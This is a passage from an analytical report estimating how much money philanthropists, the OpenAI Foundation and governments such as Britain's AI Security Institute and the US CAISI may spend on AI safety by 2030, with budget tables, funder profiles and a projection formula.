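The yearly amount depends on how long the Foundation takes to spend the money and how much of it goes to AI safety. The table assumes equal spending every year.

| Spending period | All programmes in the commitment | 10% to AI safety | 25% to AI safety | 50% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $5 billion a year | $500 million | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
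| 10 years | $2.5 billion a year | $250 million | $625 million | $1.25 billion |
| 20 years | $1.25 billion a year | $125 million | $313 million | $625 million |

The first grants give a rough estimate of the share of the $25 billion that will go to AI safety. AI resilience received $130 million and life sciences $100 million, so resilience received 57% of the money that counts towards the commitment. If a quarter of the resilience money is for AI safety, the safety share is about 14%. If three-quarters is, the share is about 42%. Both figures are based on one early batch of grants, and the Foundation could easily change the balance as its health programme grows.

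Spending the $25 billion over five years would take $5 billion a year, a very steep increase. At $1 billion a year, the money would last 25 years, and in practice longer, because part of the current spending goes to jobs and communities. Even spending it over 20 years would take $1.25 billion a year from two programmes that together had announced about $230 million by June 2026. The pace will probably rise, since the Foundation is still hiring and has not finished its first full year of grantmaking, but nothing it has published supports a jump to $5 billion a year.

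In the middle case in the table, the Foundation spends the $25 billion over ten years and 25% of it goes to AI safety, which comes to $625 million a year. That is slightly more than all philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025 and an eighth of the $5 billion yardstick for 2030. Even the highest figure in the table is only half of the yardstick. If the Foundation gives less at first and more later, its grants in 2030 could be above or below the annual average, depending on when the increase comes.

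### No legal minimum, and what the attorneys general negotiated

US law puts little pressure on the Foundation to spend faster. The New York Times report describes the OpenAI Foundation as "not private", so the 5% payout rule for private foundations does not appear to apply to it.

If the OpenAI Foundation spent 5% of its $167 billion in year-end assets each year, or about $8.4 billion, it would exhaust the $25 billion in three years. The $41 million it granted in 2025 was about 0.02% of those assets, and the $1 billion it has approved since then is 0.6%.

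Even where the rule applies, it does not guarantee that money reaches independent groups. The Indonesian article *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (JawaPos, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's private foundation granted nearly $400 million in 2025, about 2.5% of its $16 billion in assets, and that more than three-quarters of the grant money went to another nonprofit he had founded. A foundation that falls short may owe an excise tax, but it can make up the difference the next year.

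The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the restructuring. They decided not to after negotiating commitments on governance and safety, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Finalizes Shift to Public-Benefit Company as Microsoft Takes 27% Stake*. Taylor wrote that OpenAI "made several changes" because of the talks, but did not list them. The structure that came out of the negotiations has these safeguards:

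- The nonprofit keeps control of the company through its power over the board.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation oversees safety practices across OpenAI, the company included, and can halt the release of a new model.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a director of the Foundation only. OpenAI also promised that a second director would give up a company board seat within a year, by late October 2026.

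All of these concern who controls OpenAI and how safely it operates. None sets a minimum for the Foundation's grants, a deadline for the $25 billion or a share for AI safety, so the board decides all three.

### Shared directors

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Kolter, the eighth, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. After the promised second departure, six people would still sit on both boards.

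*OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants* (Almeida, 2026), a blog post from a company that serves grant applicants, lists this shared governance as one reason to scrutinise the pledge. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that people tend to focus on whether the wealth goes to charity, but that it matters just as much whether OpenAI's products serve humanity as its founders intended. In October 2026, Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had decided how transparent its giving would be or who would choose the beneficiaries.

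The overlap matters more for AI safety than for Alzheimer's research because the Foundation intends to pay for independent tests of AI models and stronger industry standards. A critical test result could delay an OpenAI product, and a strict standard could raise the company's costs. Either would tend to lower the value of the shares that fund the grants. The directors who oversee those grants are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

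OpenAI says the arrangement keeps its mission and business moving together and avoids "fragmented governance". Taylor adds that the Foundation will have more to give if the company succeeds. This is a reasonable case for coordination, but the conflict of interest remains because the company's success also gives the Foundation more to lose when a grantee's work hurts OpenAI.

The Foundation's community grants better protect recipients' independence. Grantees can spend the money as they choose and use any company's AI tools or none. Safety researchers would need a comparable guarantee that they can publish findings unfavorable to OpenAI without losing their funding.

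## Established funders and new donors

Outside the OpenAI Foundation, AI safety philanthropy still depends mostly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends their money, made about 70% of the field's grants in 2025. It also accounts for more than half of the $1.85 billion projected for 2026 in Manifund's tally.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Plans for 2026 | Source of the money |
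|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, plus outside donors |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million, including nuclear risk | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | Up to $100 million for all causes | Unclear; it also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn; Moskovitz added $29 million in 2026 |
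| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | About $20 million | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt |
| Navigation Fund | Some part of the $60 million or more it gave to all causes | No figure | Jed McCaleb's cryptocurrency fortune |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $10 million | About $10 million | Several donors |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3 million | Closing | Mostly individual donors |
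| Lightcone Commons | Not yet open | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

Many of the smaller figures are rough. For example, the figure for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is a yearly average of the $30 million it has raised over three years, and its actual grants could be lower.

### Coefficient's $1 billion for AI and the "one-off" surge

Coefficient plans to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, which seems to conflict with Smith's figures. Smith reported $2 billion for all of Coefficient's causes, about half of it for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. If the other half went to AI safety, nothing would be left for biosecurity, farm animals or the rest of Coefficient's health work.

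The most likely explanation is that the $2 billion figure is too low. Coefficient directed just over $1 billion in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In late August 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it had already spent more than twice as much that year as in all of 2025. The known amounts also total at least $2.15 billion, before counting any other programme: $1 billion for GiveWell, over $1 billion for AI and over $150 million for biosecurity.

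Some of Coefficient's $1 billion for GiveWell may also go out after 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) calls the commitment "near-term". GiveWell expected its 2026 grants from all donors to approach or exceed $1 billion, and had committed a little over $400 million by July. Unless its grants go well past $1 billion, part of Coefficient's money will reach charities in 2027.

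In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a rise from $175 million and called this increase in global health funding "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) then extended the faster pace to the whole health portfolio for 2026 and 2027. Coefficient has not described its AI increase as one-off, and it aims to keep scaling its AI and biosecurity grants for as long as it finds opportunities worth backing.

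The $1 billion for AI is consistent with the rest of Coefficient's budget, and Coefficient doesn't present it as temporary. But it would be unwise to assume the same amount for every year to 2030, because Coefficient's plans can be very wrong even within a year. In March 2026 Berger warned in his letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would concentrate on starting organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. Six months later Coefficient was on track to nearly triple its AI commitments.

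### How long Coefficient can keep this up

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, and Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that they were approaching "a spend-down rate", one that would use up their wealth instead of preserving it. In December 2025, Coefficient reported that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, but without a dollar total, outsiders can't work out how many years of giving remain. Giving $1 billion a year to AI safety from 2026 through 2030 would total $5 billion, about as much as the couple had given to all causes by the time of Tuna's interview.

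AI safety also competes with other causes for Coefficient's money. Berger wrote in his letter that Coefficient still faces some zero-sum budget decisions between causes, even though nearly every programme had a larger budget in 2026.

The timing of the surge is another reason to expect Good Ventures to give less later. Coefficient Giving argues that funders who have cash now should spend it early, because donors whose wealth is still in company shares will be able to give more later. In global health, it thinks the future money is as likely to far exceed its expectations as to be low or zero. It is also speeding up its AI grants, partly because it expects the same wave of donations. Good Ventures can step back if the new donors arrive, but if they don't, it will have less left to give in 2030 than if it had spent evenly.

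Coefficient thinks that AI could transform the world within a few years, which also makes grants before 2030 look more valuable than grants in 2030. But a couple who want to spend down their wealth might keep annual giving high until the money runs out, possibly well after 2030.

Outside donors could allow Coefficient to give more. They supplied over $200 million of its 2025 total across all causes, more than double the 2024 amount. Coefficient expanded the team that works with donors from two people to ten, and has since hired Joe Huston to lead it and to expand its advice for major philanthropists. When Smith asked how large Coefficient might become, Berger said "we have basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will decide separately.

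Coefficient now donates any equity from its for-profit AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, so its investments in AI safety companies won't add to its AI budget.

### Longview's sudden growth

Longview Philanthropy advises donors who give over $1 million a year. The total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, almost three times what it directed in all of 2025.

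Longview Philanthropy's 2025 total probably counts all the money it directs, whether or not the money passes through its accounts. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* combined private funds, public funds and advice to individual donors in that figure. According to Longview's *Grantmaking*, donors can pay for a recommended grant from their own foundation or donor-advised fund, or Longview can pay from one of its pooled funds. The grants cover nuclear weapons and biological threats as well as AI.

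The $89 million the website listed for the end of 2025 looks too low. Longview says it directed more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, so those two years account for up to about $90 million. That leaves very little for 2018 to 2023. Either the $89 million covered only some of Longview's grants or the website was out of date. If the website was out of date, some of the $177 million belongs to earlier years, and Longview's growth in 2026 was less sudden than it looks.

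Longview's pooled funds are unlikely to explain the rise. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that its private AI fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Unless that fund grew many times over, most of the new money must have come from donors who paid for grants directly.

The names of these donors are not public. Longview Philanthropy's job advertisement *Account Manager, Advising* describes Longview's AI safety donors as people "who are themselves technical experts", which would fit staff at AI companies. The total also jumped in the same half-year as Anthropic's February share sale for employees. This evidence is circumstantial, but if Anthropic employees did supply the money, some of the wealth described in the projections has already reached AI safety groups. Adding future Anthropic donations to Longview's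 2026 total would then count part of that wealth twice.

Longview has no large fortune of its own, so the most it can direct depends on how many rich people take its advice. Growing from $60 million to $200 million a year would take 140 new donors who each give $1 million a year, or 14 who each give $10 million. In an earlier advertisement, *Head of Development Operations*, Longview Philanthropy said it expected to pass $100 million in 2026 and could multiply this in later years.

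Longview also depends partly on Coefficient for its own budget. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, gave Longview about $16 million in general support. That money can pay staff who find donors with no connection to Moskovitz and Tuna.

### The smaller funders

Jaan Tallinn's giving may have grown less than the table suggests. Without Moskovitz's $29 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total for 2026 is $35 million, the same as the year before. Tallinn is also putting money into Lightcone Commons, which chooses grants the same way as the fund but plans four rounds a year. The most he could give in 2030 depends heavily on how much Anthropic stock he still owns.

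Macroscopic funds AI, animal welfare, and work on reasoning and democracy. Its AI grants focus on misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between advanced systems, so some of these grants would also fall outside a strict definition of AI safety. Macroscopic plans to give at most $100 million in 2026. If half of that maximum went to AI safety, it would be $50 million.

Schmidt Sciences' funding for AI safety is limited more by its interest in the field than by the Schmidts' wealth. It funds several fields of academic science, and much of its AI programme aims to make AI more useful or more capable. Its safety programme made 27 grants totalling $10 million in 2025. The Schmidts could afford far more, but nothing in their plans suggests a large increase.

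The Navigation Fund started with an endowment of about $1 billion and made about $60 million in grants for 2025, or about 6% of that initial amount. It could keep up this pace through 2030 even if its investments earned nothing, since five more years would use about $300 million. The fund also supports other causes, so its AI safety grants are probably much smaller than its total grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing after making more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. EA Funds, which ran it, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that has about $1 million so far and is seeking more. Most of the new fund's grants will be below $150,000, and it doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million. These sums hardly affect the field's total, but they matter for later years because a new organisation often needs a small first grant before it can apply for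 a large one.

### Donors who entered in 2025 and 2026

Few large new donors to AI safety have appeared, apart from Longview's unnamed clients. The biggest newcomer in Manifund's tally is the Astralis Foundation, whose $100 million for 2026 may include other donors' money. Smaller programmes add little. For example, Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports just over $1 million in grants from a fund that covers global catastrophic risks.

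Traditional foundations have brought larger sums, though mostly for other purposes. The Humanity AI initiative made its first joint grants in May 2026. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $8 million for a first group of organisations and $10 million reserved for an open call. In *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, the MacArthur Foundation announced another $10 million of its own to support the initiative, bringing the total to $28 million.

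Anthropic's corporate gifts are even larger. TNW reports a $200 million commitment with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. Neither is a grant for AI safety research, so this $350 million does not belong in a projection of the field's funding.

### Money for political campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports congressional candidates who favour safety rules for AI, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year, about six times Anthropic's gift, to elect candidates who want lighter regulation.

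A private foundation could not have made the same gift. US foundations are tax-exempt charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which forbids them to support or oppose candidates for public office. A foundation that breaks the rule can lose its exemption and owes a tax on the money it spent. Foundations may pay for policy research and give general support to public charities that do limited lobbying, but they may not earmark grants for lobbying. Donor-advised funds can't pay for election campaigns either, because the charities that hold the accounts are under the same ban. An Anthropic employee who has already moved shares into a donor-advised fund can no longer spend that money on an election.

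Social welfare organisations, registered under section 501(c)(4), may lobby without a fixed limit and do some campaigning, but their donors get no charitable tax deduction. Companies and individuals can also give unlimited sums to political committees that spend independently of candidates. Moskovitz and Tuna could therefore support such groups from their personal wealth, although Good Ventures could not pay for an election campaign.

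Manifund's totals cover philanthropy, so they exclude the $20 million for Public First. Political giving tends to rise and fall with elections, so averaging it over several years would be misleading. A donor might give little in 2029 and then spend heavily in 2030, when the United States will hold congressional elections.

### What these funders could give in 2030 without AI-company wealth

The table gives three estimates of what the remaining funders could provide if no money from Anthropic or OpenAI shares reached AI safety by 2030, whether through employees, founders, early investors or the OpenAI Foundation. Moskovitz's Facebook fortune would still be available in this scenario.

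| Funder | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $350 million | $675 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons | $35 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| Other funders | $30 million | $50 million | $150 million |
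| Total | about $0.5 billion | about $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion |

In the low column, every funder returns to about its 2025 level. In the high column, they all repeat their 2026 plans, Macroscopic gives everything to AI safety and Astralis provides its full $100 million. That column subtracts Moskovitz's $34 million from the fourth row because Coefficient's row may already include it. None of the columns includes the Navigation Fund, which could add at most about $60 million at its 2025 pace.

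The middle column is a judgement. It puts Coefficient halfway between its 2025 and 2026 levels, because Good Ventures is spending early and would have less left if the expected donors never came. For Longview it uses the $100 million target from before the jump in its total, since the later growth may already depend on AI-company wealth. Macroscopic and Astralis may also depend on that wealth, but their sources of money are unclear.

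The middle estimate of $0.9 billion for 2030 would be well above the 2025 level but only about half of what Manifund expects for 2026. It is less than a fifth of the $5 billion yardstick, and even the high estimate is less than a third. Coefficient supplies almost three-quarters of the middle estimate, so the total depends mainly on how fast Moskovitz and Tuna decide to spend their remaining money.

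## Government institutes and research budgets

Governments will probably spend about $0.2 billion on AI safety in 2030 (range $0.1–0.5 billion). That is less than a quarter of the $0.9 billion that established philanthropists could give without any wealth from AI companies. Britain accounts for about half of the $0.2 billion. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, gives its main testing centre about $10 million a year in regular funding, less than a sixth of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give in 2026.

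### How far ahead governments budget

Britain sets departmental budgets for several years at a time in a spending review. The 2025 review fixed day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and capital budgets until 2029–30, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). The government counts research as capital spending, so research plans already run to March 2030.

The United States Congress approves most agency budgets one year at a time. A fiscal year starts on 1 October and takes the name of the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2030 begins in October 2029. Congress often approves budgets late. It had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law, which generally continues the previous year's funding, keeps the government open until 11 December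 2026.

The European Union sets annual budgets within a seven-year spending framework. The current framework ends in December 2027, and the next covers 2028 to 2034. Once the EU adopts it, that framework will be the only one of the three budgets to cover all of 2030.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests powerful AI models, often before release, and researches how to make them safer. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute would get £240 million. DSIT's research plans, published that October, showed that this sum covers four years (DSIT, 2025).

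| Financial year (April to March) | DSIT's plan | With the extra £120 million spread over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £66 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £60 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £100 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | £100 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £100 million |

The original plan would have cut the institute's budget to £60 million a year, 9% less than in 2025/26. DSIT described this as enough "to maintain current operations", but with inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 16% less than the 2025/26 budget did. DSIT's research budget as a whole grows faster than inflation over the same period.

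In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The increase came after security incidents during testing that involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* cites these incidents as a source of pressure on governments. The Treasury announcement does not give a period for the £120 million, but it does specify three years for a smaller item, £23 million for the AI Economics Institute. If AISI's money also covers three years, the institute will have about £100 million a year, or $134 million at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. If AISI spends it in two years, its annual budget will reach £120 million and then fall back to £60 million in 2029/30, just before the end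 of the projection period.

DSIT also warns that its figures are a guide. It can move money between years or take it from programmes that perform poorly, and it might increase funding for successful ones.

The rest of the October package, worth about £600 million in total, adds little to AI safety funding. The largest item, £165 million for biosecurity, will pay for using AI to detect biological threats and for medical countermeasures. Another £130 million will go to cyber defence. Only part of this money fits the definition of AI safety, as with the OpenAI Foundation's grants in the same two fields. The biosecurity laboratory will also get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it can't use to pay researchers.

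AISI changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work would not change. The new focus fits the usual definition of AI safety at least as well as the old one, so the renaming is no reason to count less of the institute's budget as safety funding.

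### British grants to outside researchers

Only part of AISI's budget reaches independent research groups. In May 2024 the institute offered up to £8.5 million to UK-based researchers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. A £5 million programme followed in March 2025, offering researchers worldwide grants of up to £200,000 each. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists human oversight of AI systems among the programme's four subjects.

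AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend, in grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, partly because OpenAI and other companies had contributed. Adding the full amount to AISI's budget would count AISI's own contribution twice, and some of the other partners, such as Schmidt Sciences, already appear in the philanthropic totals.

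The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky long-term research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. Spread over four years, that would be about £15 million a year. DSIT plans to raise ARIA's total budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, and will look for chances to add more. ARIA could therefore easily afford a second programme of this size, but it funds many fields and need not spend the increase on AI.

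### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials presented the new name as a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. CAISI still tests advanced models, and its regular funding has hardly changed.

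Three amounts are easy to confuse in the US figures. The president requests a budget, Congress may authorise a programme up to a set amount, and a separate appropriation provides the money. An agency can't spend money that Congress has authorised but not appropriated.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Authorised for CAISI | Appropriated for CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None, because the institute did not exist yet | Nothing | $10 million |
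| 2025 | Nearly $50 million more for NIST's AI work, including the institute | Nothing | $10 million |
| 2026 | A $150 million cut to NIST research and standards work | Nothing | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $28 million for CAISI | $20 million a year in a House bill, not yet law | Not settled; stopgap funding until 11 December |

The appropriations for the first three years come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. For 2025, the Biden administration asked for a large increase, but the institute got $10 million, the same as the year before.

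For 2026, the agreement quoted by Federal Budget IQ sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. The other $45 million pays for broader AI work, some of which, such as research on how to evaluate models, could count as safety research. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 20 other organisations asked Congress to increase both amounts.

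Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, because it also received a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. The loan is split over two years, so it can't support a projection to 2030. Britain's AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff even before the October increase.

The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a briefing for the agency's advisers. The $11 million is slightly more than the $10 million that Congress set aside. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Excluding CAISI, the cut would be about $132 million, or 16%. Some of the new CAISI money would also serve aims other than safety,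 since the request includes spreading American AI abroad and analysing Chinese models as well as testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

The House bill gives the laboratories slightly less than the president requested, $725.4 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee published its own text on 12 November 2026. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026), gives NIST $1.1 billion in all and no separate figure for CAISI. Neither chamber's total shows whether CAISI will get its $28 million.

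NIST's total budget is a poor guide to AI safety funding. It rose from $1.16 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026, after Congress refused the president's proposed cuts. But $663 million of the 2026 total went to projects, many of them outside NIST, that individual members of Congress chose. Funding for the agency's own laboratories fell by $13 million.

Supporters in Congress want much more for CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law. The bill authorises $20 million a year, but Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it because no one could yet know what CAISI would require. According to Transformer's sources,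 the obstacle was a House rule that bars new bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million. If so, authorising $100 million would require raising the ceiling as well as support for CAISI.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", particularly to recruit experts who earn far more at private companies. So the administration, the bill's sponsor and the senior Democrat on the committee all favour an increase. The most likely outcome is still $20–30 million, because that is what the president has requested and what the House bill would allow.

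More money may not buy more public research. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

### Other US research agencies

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the basic computer science research at American universities. In 2023 it awarded about $11 million for research on safe machine-learning systems through a programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, so part of that money already counts as philanthropy. These grants are a tiny part of the NSF's budget and may not rise or fall with it.

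The president asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 54% for fiscal 2027. The House committee's bill provides $7 billion, about $1.5 billion less than in 2026, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The Senate committee proposes $8.8 billion. Congress largely refused similar cuts for fiscal 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. A projection based on the president's request would therefore probably be too low for the NSF, although the same method would have produced too high a figure for the AI Safety Institute in 2025.

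Defence agencies also pay for relevant research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on protecting AI systems from deliberately misleading inputs. This work is mainly meant to make military systems dependable, and it is hard to say how much of it would also prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

The federal government pledged a much larger sum, $5 billion, in July 2026 for using AI in scientific research, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. This funding has little to do with safety.

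### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Neither of the administration's autumn initiatives appears to bring new money for safety research. In the voluntary accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would check whether their systems behave as designed (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The companies would presumably pay the auditors themselves. That could create work for independent testing groups, but as company spending it falls outside the count of AI safety funding.

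On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role. Its charter includes finding ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The force could recommend a larger CAISI, but Congress would have to fund it.

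### The European Union and four smaller institutes

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. It enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models and also promotes the use of AI, so only some of its staff work on severe risks. In 2025 it offered multi-year contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing such risks, including chemical and biological weapons and loss of control.

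Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, could provide far more. The Commission proposed €175 billion for its successor in 2028–2034, or about €25 billion a year, so each 0.1% spent on AI safety would be €25 million a year. Horizon Europe has funded research on trustworthy AI, a broad term that also covers fairness, privacy and ordinary reliability. DSIT, which has to budget for Britain's contribution, calls the size of the next programme "currently uncertain" and has set money aside for only the first two years.

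Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have smaller institutes. The table lists the money or staff their governments announced around launch, and current budgets may differ.

| Country | Institute | Announced money or staff | How far it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Opened in November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | March 2029 |
| Japan | Opened in February 2024 within a government IT agency | A few dozen staff | Yearly budgets |
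| South Korea | Opened in November 2024 within a state research institute | About 30 staff planned | Yearly budgets |
| Singapore | Named in 2024, at an existing university centre | S$50 million for the centre, announced in 2022 | No funding announced to 2030 |

Canada's C$10 million a year (about $7 million) is roughly two-thirds of CAISI's regular appropriation. The Canadian funding ends before 2030 unless a later budget renews it.

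### Public money in 2030

The next table gives three estimates for 2030. In the flat column, governments keep to their regular budgets and published plans, and AISI has already spent its extra £120 million. In the rising column, AISI keeps £100 million a year and CAISI gets the $100 million Obernolte wants. In the cut column, AISI loses a quarter of its planned £60 million and CAISI loses half of its appropriation.

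| Source | Cut | Flat | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | $60 million | $80 million | $134 million |
| Other British research, including ARIA | $0 | $20 million | $40 million |
| CAISI | $5 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Other US research | $10 million | $30 million | $75 million |
| European Union | $10 million | $30 million | $75 million |
| Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore | $15 million | $30 million | $60 million |
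| Total | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | about $0.5 billion |

The rows for AISI and CAISI are based on published budgets or proposals. The other rows are judgements, because governments rarely separate research on severe risks from other work on AI, and a broader definition could easily double them. Even then, public money would be well below the $5 billion yardstick, since the rising total is a tenth of that amount.

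If CAISI got the $28 million in the president's request instead of $10 million, the flat total would rise by less than a tenth. The British budget affects the total more, because the difference between £60 million and £100 million a year for AISI is about $54 million, several times CAISI's regular funding.

A serious AI incident could push spending above the figures in the rising column. Within months of the summer's security failures, Britain promised AISI £120 million on top of its existing plan. If that money covers the three years after 2026/27, it raises the institute's budget for those years by two-thirds, from £180 million to £300 million.

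### Decisions that will settle the budgets

- **11 December 2026.** The US stopgap law expires. Congress can pass the fiscal 2027 bills or extend the stopgap, which would probably keep CAISI close to its 2026 funding. Committee bills are only proposals until then, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) notes.
- **3 January 2027.** The current Congress ends. Obernolte's bill lapses if it has not become law, as does the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill to establish CAISI in law that MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes. Their sponsors would have to start again.
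- **Early February 2027.** The Super Intelligence Force's report is due, if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement. The president's request for fiscal 2028 should follow at around the same time.
- **2027.** Britain plans its next spending review, which could revise AISI's budget.
- **By the end of 2027.** EU governments and the European Parliament must agree the 2028–2034 framework, including the research programme.
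- **2029.** A new US president takes office in January, and Congress then decides the fiscal 2030 budget. Britain must hold a general election by August, so a different government may set AISI's budget for most of 2030.

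## How a shareholding becomes yearly grants, and the published projections

AI safety funding could reach about $4.2 billion in 2030 if Anthropic's shares hold their listing price and donors give at moderate rates. Roughly $3.1 billion of that would come from Anthropic and OpenAI shares, and the rest from established funders and governments. The total could easily be half or double that, mainly because nobody knows how fast the new donors will give or how much of their giving will go to AI safety.

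Projections of this kind multiply four numbers:

yearly AI safety grants = charitable assets × share that can be sold × payout rate × safety share

For example, suppose a donor has pledged shares worth $10 billion and can sell half of them. If the donor gives away 10% of the saleable half each year, and a fifth of that money goes to AI safety, the field receives $100 million a year.

The method predates Anthropic's boom. When the company was rumoured to be worth $60 billion, akrolsmir was working out how Manifund should reward its staff for donating, and multiplied that valuation by several fractions to get about $90 million. Applying the same fractions to the $1.5 trillion listing valuation gives about $2.25 billion.

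### Assets and the share that can be sold

At the listing price of $83, the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion, and the employees' pledges and the company match are worth $66 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is worth about $300 billion at the valuation investors were discussing in December 2026.

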